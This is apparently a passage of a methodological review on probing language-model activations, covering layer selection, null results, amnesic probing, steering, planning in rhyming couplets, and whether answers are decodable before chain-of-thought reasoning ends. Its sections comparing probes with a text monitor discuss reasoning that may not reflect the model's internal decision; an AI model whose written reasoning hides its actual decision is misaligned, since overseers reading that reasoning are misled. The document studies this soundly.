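Researchers who probe every layer of a 64-layer model have 64 chances to find a good probe at each token. If none of the layers contains the information and each probe is tested on 100 balanced examples, the scores will scatter around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best one would reach about 62 percent on average. Neighboring layers have similar activations, which reduces this inflation, but trying several token positions and probe settings increases it.

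The layer should be chosen on different data from those used for the final score. *Why2Speak* does this with nested cross-validation, in which each round sets aside part of the data, chooses the layer using only the rest, and tests on the part set aside. Jung and colleagues trained on 300 stories per model, chose the layer on another 100 and tested on a final 100. In one comparison, Rubin and colleagues chose the layer on two random seeds and tested it on the third. Laubrock avoids the choice by reporting the probe two thirds of the way through each network, and Ashuach and colleagues avoid it by averaging the scores over layers.

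Small leaks between these stages do not always matter much. Some of Laubrock's preparatory steps used data that later helped to choose a probe setting, but none used the final test data. Repeating the analysis with strict separation changed d′ (the distance between two classes in standard deviations) by only −0.03 on average, with changes for individual models ranging from −0.20 to +0.12.

Even a properly chosen "best layer" may mean little if probes do equally well at several layers. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks to track how deeply brackets were nested and found perfect probe accuracy at two to four consecutive layers. In one type of network, the best layer switched between two neighbors from one training run to another. Deleting the probe's direction at one of these layers reduced the network's above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14 percent, but deleting it at the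 other did not reduce accuracy at all. Jiang therefore uses the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a point of the maximum.

### When a probe finds nothing

A score at chance may only mean that the probe was unsuitable. Suppose a model has the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) when a statement is true, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when it is false. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. A nonlinear probe could get every case right by multiplying the two numbers. But more flexible probes are also better at memorizing, so researchers can't always use the most flexible one available.

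Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested their probe on signals of known strength. In their main experiment, which separates a model's final answer from the candidate it is about to mention, the probe could barely read Qwen3.5-4B's final answer at the chosen points in its reasoning. To find out whether the probe was too weak, they added the embedding of the correct answer to the activations, retrained the probe and measured its accuracy:

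| Strength of the planted signal | Accuracy (chance: 18.6%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% |
| 1 | 97.5% |

The probe could detect a signal at a tenth of full strength. If the model encodes its final answer along the planted direction, that signal is probably weaker than about a thirtieth of full strength. The model could still encode the answer along another direction, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. On a second task, accuracy stayed at chance even with a signal at a tenth of full strength, so a null result there would be much weaker evidence.

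Han and colleagues also trained larger probes on activations from before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30 percent with the smallest probe to 96 percent with one that had 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on new examples stayed between 16 and 19 percent, around chance, so the extra flexibility had only helped the probes memorize. In another experiment, some probes did not learn their training examples, and Han and colleagues discarded those results instead of counting them as evidence that the information was absent.

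### Whether the model uses the information

A model can encode information that does not help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense still reached 82.2 percent accuracy on the simplest encoder, compared with 82.4 percent after training on ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word embeddings. When a similar encoder started from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60 percent.

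Pretraining does not fully explain the result. The researchers also built an artificial task on strings of letters in which only the first letter mattered, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. This shows that training on a task does not necessarily remove information the task doesn't require. The networks were small and of older types, so the results give no estimate of how much unused information a current language model carries.

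To test for use, researchers can remove the information and see what the model does without it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an older transformer that fills in words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe and removed the direction w that it used, scaled to length one:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common class. With several classes, each round removes several directions. Finally, they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

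Any damage to the activations can hurt predictions, so the experiment included a control that removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted words with about 94 percent accuracy before any directions were removed.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
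| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT used part of speech to predict words. The starts of phrases were easy to decode, but BERT's predictions at this stage didn't depend on them, perhaps because earlier layers had already used them. Across the six properties the researchers tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of removing the property, though six is a small number for such a test.

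In a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back as extra inputs and retrained the prediction layer. This fully restored accuracy for part of speech. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 percent, so the procedure had removed other information as well. This is to be expected, since it had deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, random removal did more damage than removing the property. They then tried two methods that are more precise, deleting at most one direction per class. One uses differences between class means, and the other, LEACE, provably removes all linear information about the property. With LEACE, removing grammatical relations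 reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.1 to 86.8 percent, while random removal left it at 93.7. The property therefore matters, but removing it lowers accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

Removing too little is just as misleading, because the model may still be able to read the information from what remains. Jiang gives the example of an activation h = (y, y), which stores the same fact twice. If the probe reads the first number, deleting it leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the fact from the second. Many studies nevertheless delete only the single direction that their probe found and treat a small effect as a sign that the model doesn't use the information.

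In Jiang's networks, new probes recovered essentially all of the original accuracy after such a deletion. On two tasks (tracking whether a count is odd or even, and tracking a sequence of swaps), removing one direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. Removing directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while random removal reduced it by no more than 4 percent. The networks therefore needed information that had looked unused when only one direction was removed.

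Dobrzeniecka and colleagues criticize Jiang's method, but their criticism barely applies to these two tasks because random removal did so little harm. The method is still limited because it removes only what a linear probe can find. In one training run, the network still solved the task after the erasure, and it may have used the information in a nonlinear form.

### Steering along a probe's direction

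Probes are useful because they can find directions worth testing. If adding a probe's direction to the activations changes the model's behavior in the predicted way, that is causal evidence, which the probe's accuracy alone can't provide.

Jung and colleagues took the direction from a probe that predicted whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They added it to the activations of OLMo 3.1 32B at every token as the model wrote, and compared 100 stories per condition. At the second-highest strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points. Subtracting the direction lowered the share by 24 points. A random direction of the same size also lowered it, so a general disturbance to the activations can't explain the increase.

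But the intervention also affected how often characters' thoughts and the physical world changed, so it was not selective. At the highest strength, seven of 100 stories generated with the added direction contained no recognizable events, and eight showed disruptive repetition. These side effects matter for introspection because a model whose text is becoming incoherent may also describe itself differently, whatever the added direction represents.

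A probe that scores well may not give a useful direction for steering. Gemma 4 31B had the highest probe scores of the four models, yet steering it in either direction reduced the share of relationship events at higher strengths, and much of its text degenerated. Jung and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects the model or details of the method, such as the layer they chose.

Successful steering also doesn't show what the model does when nobody intervenes. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed a model's output as if it had altered a feature, but worked through a pathway that is normally dormant. In OLMo, the steering continued throughout the story, so it doesn't show that the activation at the end of one event normally determines the next event. Even if the activation did, it would not necessarily represent anything as OLMo's own plan.

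A failed attempt at steering, like a failed probe, needs a check that the method can work at all. Han and colleagues tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B toward a different candidate. They first tested the method at the point where the model was about to write its answer, where it should have worked if it worked anywhere. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses what their probe had found.

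## Probes that find plans and answers before they are written

Next-token training scores a model on one prediction at a time, so in principle a model could do well without computing anything about later tokens until it reaches them. Researchers have tested this by probing the activations of models for text that the models have not yet written, such as the next few words, the rhyme at the end of a line, or the answer at the end of a long chain of thought. Some have also changed the activations to see whether the later text changes.

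### The next few tokens

Given the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", the open model GPT-J-6B continues with "New York". The model uses its activation at "in" to predict "New". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover "York" from the same activation.

The researchers first trained linear models on 100,000 tokens to predict the second token ahead from a single activation. At layer 14, in the middle of the network, these models were right about 25 percent of the time, slightly better than the 20.1 percent reached by a table of common token pairs. A second method recovered the token about 48 percent of the time. The researchers inserted the activation into GPT-J while the model was processing an unrelated prompt, which they had optimized to bring out the upcoming text, and the remaining layers then processed it as usual.

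The higher figure is harder to interpret, because GPT-J's layers above the transplanted activation can compute information that the activation did not yet contain. In the procedure Pal and colleagues describe, GPT-J also receives the tokens in between, so it predicts "York" with "New" already in the text. They also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95 percent where the model was more than 90 percent confident in its next token, and 26 percent where its confidence was below 30 percent.

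In ordinary text, this kind of lookahead fades quickly. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three open models continue 1,200 passages from a large text collection, and trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell with each additional token of distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than a unigram baseline, which always guesses the most frequent tokens.

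### The rhyme at the line break

A rhyming couplet is a better place to look for planning, because the first line determines what the last word must rhyme with. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

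The researchers had trained a more interpretable substitute for parts of Haiku, made of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognizable word or concept. They used it to trace which features had contributed to "rabbit". Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These included features for "rabbit" and for "habit", another possible rhyme.

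To check this in Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppressing "rabbit" alone produced a line that ended in "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, as expected if the model composes the line toward its last word.

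This is good evidence that Haiku used the information, but it comes from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan words in the other poems or their substitute model lacked the relevant features.

Ma and Rui ran a broader test on 14 open models from three families. They had each model complete 1,200 couplets and trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes closer to the rhyming word were less accurate, the opposite of the pattern in ordinary text. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe at the line break outperformed a probe one token later by as much as 38 percentage points, compared with 11 points in the 1B version. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest models showed a clear gap.

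However, the last word of the first line determines the rhyme sound, and attention can carry that sound to the line break whether or not the model later uses it from there. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. In one example, the first line ended with "a sudden sense of fright", and they inserted activations from a run in which it ended with "fear". If the patch worked, the model would finish the couplet with something like "and hoped that someone would appear". They tested five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair. The table gives the share of couplets that switched to the other run's rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position.

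| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B but had almost no effect in the other models. Those models apparently retrieve the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they generate the rhyming word. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching that last word changed the rhyme even in the late layers, after information about the original rhyme had already reached the line break.

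In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word works until around layer 30, after which patching the line break works instead. The transfer from the last word to the line break depends on five attention heads, which are separate units within attention layers. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried between the two positions, 57 percent of couplets took the other rhyme. The same change to random heads had no effect.

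These tests counted any word from the other rhyme family as a success. They show that Gemma 3 27B carries the required sound through the line break, but not that it has chosen a particular word by then, as Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit" and "habit".

### Different horizons for different tasks

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, and found no planning. They count a feature as planning only if its direction favours a specific later token when passed through the model's output layer. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the later one, and remove the later token from the text. If a feature has an effect only just before its token appears, they call it improvisation. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features that favoured "habit" had an effect only at the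 last step.

On programming tasks, the same model sometimes met the definition of planning. Nainani and colleagues could label 24 of the 60 tasks that it solved, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has the index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature favouring "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model write a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

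Another example shows that the definition can be too broad. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, and the planned token was the "2" in the formula. Nainani and colleagues traced this plan back to a lowest-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. Judging by its position, "find" comes before the words that name the number, so its activation could not have contained a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature changed the program, but disturbing an early activation can do that without removing a plan.

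Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes and trained small models of their own on artificial tasks. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes, with one code for everything the model computed on the prompt and one for its final activation at each later token. They then measured the mutual information between them:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

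Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together. The sum is zero if the codes are independent and grows as one predicts the other better. For sentences from an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens.

The pattern was different when the models had to find a path through a graph. On short paths with two intermediate steps, the computation on the prompt carried more information about the second step than about the first. The second step is next to the goal, so the model may have been working backward from the goal. Each graph had a second correct path and an incorrect decoy. After ordinary next-token training, the prompt codes shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45.

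Ustaomeroglu and colleagues made no interventions, so these results do not show that the models used the information. Some of it is bound to be present in their internal states, because the prompt largely determines what they will write. The contrasts between the two tasks, and between the unused path and the decoy, are more informative.

Across these studies, the horizon depends on the task. Haiku plans the couplet and Gemma 2 2B does not, but these results don't necessarily conflict. Ma and Rui found an effective line break only in the largest Gemma 3 model, so a 2B model from the previous generation would be unlikely to have one. Size can't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B lacks one too.

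### The answer before the reasoning ends

A model's chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and the answer seems to emerge at the end. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answer is already available much earlier. The study used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, and two four-option multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly needs recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

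At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

- **Attention probe.** A trained classifier uses the activations at all tokens so far.
- **Forced answer.** The researchers cut off the reasoning, prompt the model to answer at once, and compare its probabilities for A, B, C and D.
- **Text monitor.** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and says which answer it is heading for, or "N/A" if the text doesn't yet point to one.

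The attention probe was necessary because an ordinary linear probe on a single token failed. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, the linear probe averaged 31.9 percent across positions, barely above chance, which was about 28 percent. The attention probe reached 88.0 percent. In its simplest form, such a probe learns a query q and uses it to weight the activations before classifying them:

w_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

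p(answer) = softmax(W Σ_t w_t h_t + b)

The model seems to store information about its answer only at certain tokens, so a probe on an arbitrary token will usually miss it. An attention probe can learn which tokens contain it.

On MMLU-Redux, both the attention probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 percent before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

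To put a number on this, they compared slopes. Suppose that over the course of the reasoning, a probe's accuracy rises from 85 to 95 percent and the monitor's from 15 to 95 percent. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.80, and the difference is 0.70. Boppana and colleagues averaged such differences over short stretches of the reasoning:

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
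|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These are differences in how fast accuracy rises, so 0.417 does not mean the probe was 41.7 points more accurate. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much sharper for R1 than for GPT-OSS. The probes used on GPQA-Diamond were trained only on MMLU-Redux, and their accuracy dropped to 68 percent for R1 and 51 percent for GPT-OSS. But poor transfer can't fully explain the contrast, because the forced answers, which need no probe, show it too.

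The reasoning adds little to many answers to easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as a probe was 95 percent confident, it used 68 percent fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 percent of its original accuracy. But when an answer is available early, R1 may have already settled on it, or may only have what it needs to produce it quickly. Forcing an early answer can't show which is true, because the model runs through all its layers again when it receives the new prompt and could work out the answer then.

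The comparison with the monitor also provides little evidence about privileged access, because Gemini was instructed not to solve the question itself. The monitor measures whether R1 has committed to an answer in the text so far. A strong reader who ignored the instruction would often predict R1's answer without seeing any reasoning, on questions that R1 can answer from memory.

The word "performative" also need not imply pretence. Boppana and colleagues themselves point out that developers mainly reward such models for correct outcomes, not for brevity. A model trained this way may write long deliberations on easy questions because nothing in its training discouraged them.

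### Changes of mind

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". If these phrases were just a habit of style, they should be as common when the probe's confidence is high as when it is low. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark every step in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realization. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout, which were 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU-Redux.

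These confident responses contained 20 such turns per thousand steps, compared with 45 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the numbers were 53 and 96. The turns are about half as common when the probe's confidence is high from the start. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's output.

If a written change of mind reflects an internal one, the two should also happen at about the same time. They did in one of R1's responses, to a question about the output of Python 3 code. The probe had come to predict, with high confidence, the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, R1's text noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched answers. Across many responses, the pattern was unreliable. On MMLU-Redux, written reconsideration was twice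 as likely in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's output as at other times, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. The results also varied considerably with the length of the window and the minimum size of shift counted.

### The final answer or the next candidate

A probe can predict the final answer correctly just by detecting the next word. Reasoning often names several candidates before it settles on one, and just before the model writes a name, its activation has to make that name likely. If that name happens to be the final answer, the probe may seem to have detected a decision.

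Han and colleagues separated the candidate a model is about to mention from its final answer by probing at moments when the two differ. They used an artificial task in which a model must find the correct candidate among several. Qwen3.5-4B got 98.7 percent of these problems right. In each response, they took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the model had not yet named the right one. At that token, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

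The first probe was right 96.6 percent of the time, against a chance level of 23.4 percent. The second was right 22.1 percent of the time, against 18.6 percent. This is about 1.7 standard errors above chance, well short of the 3 that Han and colleagues had required in advance. They summarize the contrast as an emission gap:

Δ = [accuracy for next candidate − 1/(K−1)] − [accuracy for final answer − 1/K]

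K is the number of candidates. The first chance level is higher because the next candidate is always wrong, which leaves K − 1 possibilities. The gap was 0.70 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B.

We would expect an activation to encode the word the model is about to write, so the 96.6 percent is unsurprising. The other probe's failure is more informative, and something similar happens at the end of the response, where the model writes its conclusion. The final-answer probe was at chance, with 18.2 percent, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared there. It reached 39.3 percent four tokens before and 85.7 percent one token before. Someone who probed only that last token might mistake the encoding of what the model was about to write for evidence that it had already decided on an answer.

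Han and colleagues also report a case with the opposite result. They let Qwen3-8B reason before answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and used attention probes over the whole text so far, as in Boppana and colleagues' study. They fixed the rules before generating the data. Again they used only moments when the next option mentioned was not the final answer. The probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63.

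Two checks support the idea that this second probe had found Qwen's own answer. On the 102 questions that Qwen got wrong, the probe predicted Qwen's wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one only 11.5 percent of the time, so it was not just solving the questions itself. It also beat its baseline by 40 points before the text had mentioned any option. The size of the difference between the two probes is less informative, because the next option keeps changing during a response and is therefore harder to predict than the final answer, which stays the same.

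The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the positions and the kind of probe, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out by running two models on both tasks under one protocol, but the probes for the next candidate did not train properly on the artificial task, so the tasks could not be compared. In an exploratory run on MMLU, the results for Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer at one of two layers. The same model had shown the opposite pattern on the artificial task, so a difference between models is probably not the main explanation.

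The counterexample is the closer match for the reasoning models in *Reasoning Theater* because it uses a similar test and probe. Han and colleagues accept that an answer may be readable early on easy questions, but they object to treating this as proof that the model has decided.

Their attempts to test this causally did not succeed. As described earlier, steering toward a different candidate failed even at the point where it should have worked best. They then replaced the whole layer-20 activation before a mention of one candidate with the activation from before a mention of another. The model wrote the other candidate in 70.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without any intervention.

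The test is weak evidence that the next word and the final answer depend on separate information, because it was exploratory and Han and colleagues had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none. Replacing the entire activation just before a word also changes whatever the model needs to write that word, so the first result was nearly inevitable. Han and colleagues mention that Cox and colleagues had more success with steering and could change answers that were decodable before the reasoning began.

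### Before and after the reasoning

The probe's position matters just as much for decisions about whether to act. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. The probe's AUROC was 0.664 before the chain of thought, close to the text classifier's 0.631, and rose to 0.976 after it.

The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of that version's prompt reached 0.997. In both versions, the high score comes just before the model outputs its decision. The reasoning model may form its decision as it writes, while the fine-tuned model has decided from the start. But a probe at that point may also be detecting the next token, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, or a conclusion that the reasoning text has already stated.

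Changing the text gives more direct evidence that the reasoning contributes. Many decisions changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short, and even more changed when they replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length. Much of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the usual format, since the original model nearly always speaks up without reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning still brought the decisions closer to those after the full reasoning, so the content had a modest effect of its own.

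### Why a plan is not yet self-knowledge

Planning is compatible with next-token training because later predictions draw on stored activations, so training can shape an early activation to be useful later. This should help when a distant token constrains the ones before it, as in a rhyme or a path to a fixed goal. In ordinary prose, it rarely matters which word will come eight tokens later. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to predict several tokens at once and found no consistent difference in how far ahead they planned, which suggests that the task matters more than the training objective.

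The results on reasoning fit the view that chain of thought lets a model carry out more steps than its layers allow in a single pass. Probes find an answer early if the model can recall it in one pass, but only later in the text if the model has to write out intermediate results first. The phrase "predicts the next token" describes the model's output at each step, but the activations can also contain information about later text.

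But a plan can guide a model's writing without the model representing it as a plan. When the "rabbit" feature is active at the line break, it influences the words that follow, which is enough to explain the couplet. The experiments measured what the models wrote but did not test whether they could say in advance what they would write.

A more direct test would stop Haiku at the line break and ask which word the next line will end with. The researchers could then replace "rabbit" with "green" in the activations, leave the text unchanged, and check whether Haiku's answer changes to match. If it does, the plan affects the report. Haiku still might not represent the plan as its own, because it could compose the line internally and name the last word, much as in the self-prediction experiments.

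It is also unclear whether the plan would be the model's own or the poet's. During pretraining, a model learns to continue other people's poems, where a "rabbit" feature is most useful for anticipating what the poet will write. The model can use the same feature in the same way when it writes a poem itself. Self-knowledge would require a further state that distinguishes the word the model is about to write from a word it expects in someone else's text.

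## Probes that predict whether the model's answer is right

Probes that predict whether a model's answer is right are the most direct evidence for self-monitoring that probing has produced, because they predict the model's own performance rather than the content of its text, such as a planned rhyme. Their predictions are often quite accurate, but it is less clear whether they detect information about the model itself or only signs that a question is hard.

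### Checking answers during the reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it, try another approach and reach an answer again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed six open models at these intermediate answers. They split each chain of thought into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase like "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract each chunk's answer and compare it with the correct one. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

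The probe took the last-layer activation at the chunk's final token and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers allowed it one small hidden layer but chose a linear probe for 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

They also measured calibration, which is how well the probabilities match the facts. If a probe gives 100 answers a probability of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, it is off by 0.1 for that group. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups of similar predictions:

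ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share right in b − mean probability in b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that developers trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Test questions | AUROC, same training data | AUROC, trained on MATH | ECE, same training data | ECE, trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
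| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The MATH probe ranks answers to other mathematics problems well, but its probabilities are far off on the hardest ones.

Accuracy is less informative here because right and wrong answers are not equally common. The probe was 80 percent accurate on MATH, but the other reported scores imply that about 70 percent of the test answers were right, so always guessing "right" would have been about 70 percent accurate. On AIME, the probe was 85 percent accurate, which is slightly worse than always guessing "wrong".

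The same problem affects the claim that a probe can predict correctness before the answer is complete. Zhang and colleagues trained another probe on the ends of paragraphs within each MATH chunk to predict whether the next answer would be right. Its accuracy was about 65 percent a tenth of the way through, 69 percent halfway, 74 percent near the end and 79 percent at the peak. If the mix of right and wrong answers was similar, the probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome until late in the chunk. It could still have ranked answers usefully before then, since its training gave extra weight to the rarer class. But the accuracy figures alone are weak evidence that the probe can predict correctness early.

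### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to cut off R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning on MATH at the first answer with a high enough predicted probability of being correct.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | none |
| Probability above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |
| Probability above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |

They conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use that information. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Much of the later text made no difference to the final accuracy, but the probe had learned from thousands of answers that Gemini had marked as right or wrong, and the model had no such help in reading its own activations.

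Training may also explain the extra text, since a model trained to imitate R1's reasoning will imitate its double-checking too. The model may also use an internal sign of correctness for something other than stopping, such as choosing among several answers at the end. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore treats a probe result as evidence only of when information becomes available, unless a successful intervention backs it up.

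The researchers compared their probe with a rule that stops after a fixed number of answers. With about the same amount of computation, the rule reached roughly 82.5 percent accuracy and the probe reached 87.4 percent. But a fixed rule cannot adapt to the problem. A program that stopped once the text had given the same answer twice would have been a harder baseline to beat, and it would not need the model's activations.

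*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the model uses the information a probe detects. It patches activations from a chain of thought into runs in which the model answers directly, and labels each activation by whether the model then gets the answer right. On average, 17 percent of the activations led to a right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe therefore has to predict an activation's effect inside the model rather than whether the model's own answer was correct.

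### Forecasts before the first word

Probes can predict some of a model's behavior before it writes anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the last token of the prompt. They let a probe make a prediction only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, chosen so that at least 90 percent of its predictions on a separate set of examples were right. Otherwise, the model wrote its answer.

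In one test, the model had to decline unanswerable questions and malicious requests. The probes made predictions for over 15 percent of the prompts in one dataset, 44 percent in another and 83 percent in a third, and more than 90 percent of these predictions were right. They also predicted whether the model would break a required output format. For JSON, they made predictions for at least 8 percent of the prompts in two of three datasets, and at least 84 percent of these were right. They made no predictions for the third dataset.

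Ashok and May used probes to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, but the predictions were close to random. They suggest that a probe can't find information the model doesn't have. That may be true, but lucky guesses also make multiple-choice results harder to predict, and other researchers have had more success with open-ended questions.

A probe's forecasts can succeed without any self-monitoring by the model. For example, if a model is instructed to refuse malicious requests, a probe can predict refusals by detecting malice in the request. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) make this objection to one dataset of unanswerable questions. The dataset labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for everyone, regardless of what a particular model knows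 about mountains.

### How much the question gives away

Seo and colleagues think many correctness probes share a weakness, which is that they can rely on features of the question. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can do well by recognizing the subject. It can also learn that questions with two options are easier to guess. Some datasets list only one of several correct answers, and a probe may learn which topics have this fault.

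To measure how well such cues predict correctness, they used a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a list of numbers. A classifier then used those numbers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder holds very little factual knowledge and receives nothing from Llama, but the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

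The encoder scored highest on ParaRel, a collection of factual questions, where a probe on Llama's own activations reached 0.89. When the test topics did not occur in training, the encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, so the probe's lead doubled from 0.06 to about 0.13. Seo and colleagues take this lead as an estimate of the model's self-awareness, but it is better understood as an upper limit, because a larger encoder might extract more from the question.

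For the new topics, the researchers told Llama to answer in one word and calculated a single number from the probabilities it gave its top candidates for the first token. This number predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.73, better than the probe. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities but not its internal states.

### Recall, truth and the model's own verdict

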